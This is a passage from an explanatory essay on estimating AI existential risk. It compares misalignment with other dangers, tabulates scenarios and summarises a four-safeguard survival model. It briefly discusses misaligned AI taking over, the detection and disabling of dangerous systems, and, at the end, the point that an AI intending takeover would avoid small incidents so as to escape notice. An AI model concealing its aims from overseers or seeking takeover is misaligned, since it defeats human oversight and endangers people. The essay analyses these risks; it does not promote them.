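Governance could make the figure lower, because well-governed worlds may be more likely both to solve alignment and to avoid other dangers. For example, if half of all possible worlds are well governed, and other dangers ruin 5% of those and 25% of the rest, then other dangers ruin 15% overall. If the well-governed worlds solve alignment 60% of the time and the rest 20% of the time, three quarters of the worlds that solve it are well governed. Other dangers then ruin 10% of the worlds that solve alignment.

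| Assumption | Misalignment | Other dangers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment unsolved | 20% | 12% | 32% |
| Solved, and nothing else changes | 0% | 15% | 15% |
| Solved, and obedient AI makes misuse easier | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| Solved, but competition leaves a quarter of the misalignment risk | 5% | 14% | 19% |
| Solved in worlds that tend to be better governed | 0% | 10% | 10% |

Learning that people have solved alignment would be evidence that the world is fairly competent, so someone who learned this should expect a remaining risk of about 10%. Someone deciding whether to fund alignment research should use 15% instead, because an alignment method would not itself make governments competent.

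Some competing risks have nothing to do with AI. hadad (2026), in *P(doom | no AGI) > 0*, describes a scenario in which people stop all AI development and synthetic biologists then learn, within 10 to 20 years, to make a lethal new kind of organism. Nuclear war would also remain possible, and the median nuclear expert in the 2024 survey estimated a 5% chance of one killing more than 10 million people by 2045. Aligned AI might reduce these dangers, which is a reason to expect a lower r than current conditions suggest.

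### The input that matters most

If alignment is solved and everyone uses the method, the risk from misalignment (m) no longer affects the estimate of how much risk remains. Two people who put m at 1% and 90% could therefore agree about the remaining risk. Most public argument about p(doom) is about m.

Estimates of r differ largely because of the positions already described. Someone who thinks aligned superintelligence would handle the remaining dangers puts r close to zero, while someone who expects a coup or a slow loss of influence may put it at 30% or higher. Some of that gap is only a matter of definition, since some people count a benevolent dictatorship as a catastrophe and others do not. Estimates also depend on the period they cover, because a small yearly risk adds up over a century, as it does for nuclear war.

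*AI Survival Stories* (2025), by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, describes four ways humanity could survive. Science might never produce extremely powerful AI, or people might ban it. If it did arrive, its goals might keep it from destroying humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. In the paper's model, humanity is destroyed only if all four safeguards fail, so the probability of destruction is the product of the four chances of failure, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier safeguards have failed. Modest disagreements about these chances can therefore produce large disagreements about the overall risk.

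If each of the four safeguards has a 50% chance of working, the chance that all of them fail and humanity is destroyed is about 6%. If each has a 10% chance of working, the chance of destruction is 66%, and if each has a 90% chance, it is one in 10,000. A ninefold difference in each safeguard's chance of failing therefore changes the result 6,561-fold. Cappelen and colleagues think the most optimistic case is unreasonable and that the risk is significant, "for example at least 5%". Their estimate covers the next few thousand years and includes extinction, near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. It excludes AI gaining political control if people keep a good deal of freedom in their private lives.

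In this model, setting the chance of alignment to 100% reduces the risk to zero because Cappelen and colleagues define aligned AI as AI whose goals prevent it from destroying humanity. An AI that obeys a terrorist would not count as aligned. To apply the model to AI that is merely obedient, one would have to add the probability that its owners use it to destroy humanity. If each of the first two safeguards has a 50% chance of working, extremely powerful AI arrives in 25% of futures. If its owners destroyed humanity in 15% of those, the remaining risk would be about 4%.

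The online tool in *We made a map of the doom debate* lets people set their own probability for each route to disaster and see which assumptions affect their total most. Two people who disagree about how much risk would remain could use such a tool to find out whether they disagree about war, coups or what counts as doom.

### How much of this rests on data

Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that Hubinger's 10% sounds scientific but is not backed by data. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, is listed at 50% in one published list and 10–20% in another. In a recent interview, he called 10% "not unreasonable" but added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate" (Harford, 2026, *The problem with P(doom)*).

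There is evidence for some inputs to r, such as how often coups succeed, how long dictatorships last and how many software flaws attackers use. But all of this evidence comes from a world without reliably obedient AI, and nobody knows how much obedient AI would change these figures. There is no track record for estimating the chance that misaligned AI would take over.

Forecasts of smaller disasters are easier to check. Harford describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project that uses AI systems to forecast harms caused by AI, from the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives up to the death of a tenth of humanity. The systems estimate that the chance of AI killing a tenth of humanity is less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050, compared with 8.5% by 2050 for a catastrophe from any cause. If their forecasts of the smaller losses prove accurate, people will have some reason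 to trust their forecasts of the larger ones.

As a first measurement, investigators could use the same approach to record, for every serious AI incident, whether the system disobeyed the people in charge of it or did what a harmful person wanted. If obedient systems caused most of the damage, that would suggest that much of the risk would remain after alignment was solved. The mix might be different for the largest disasters, though, because a system that intended to take over would have a reason to avoid causing small incidents first.
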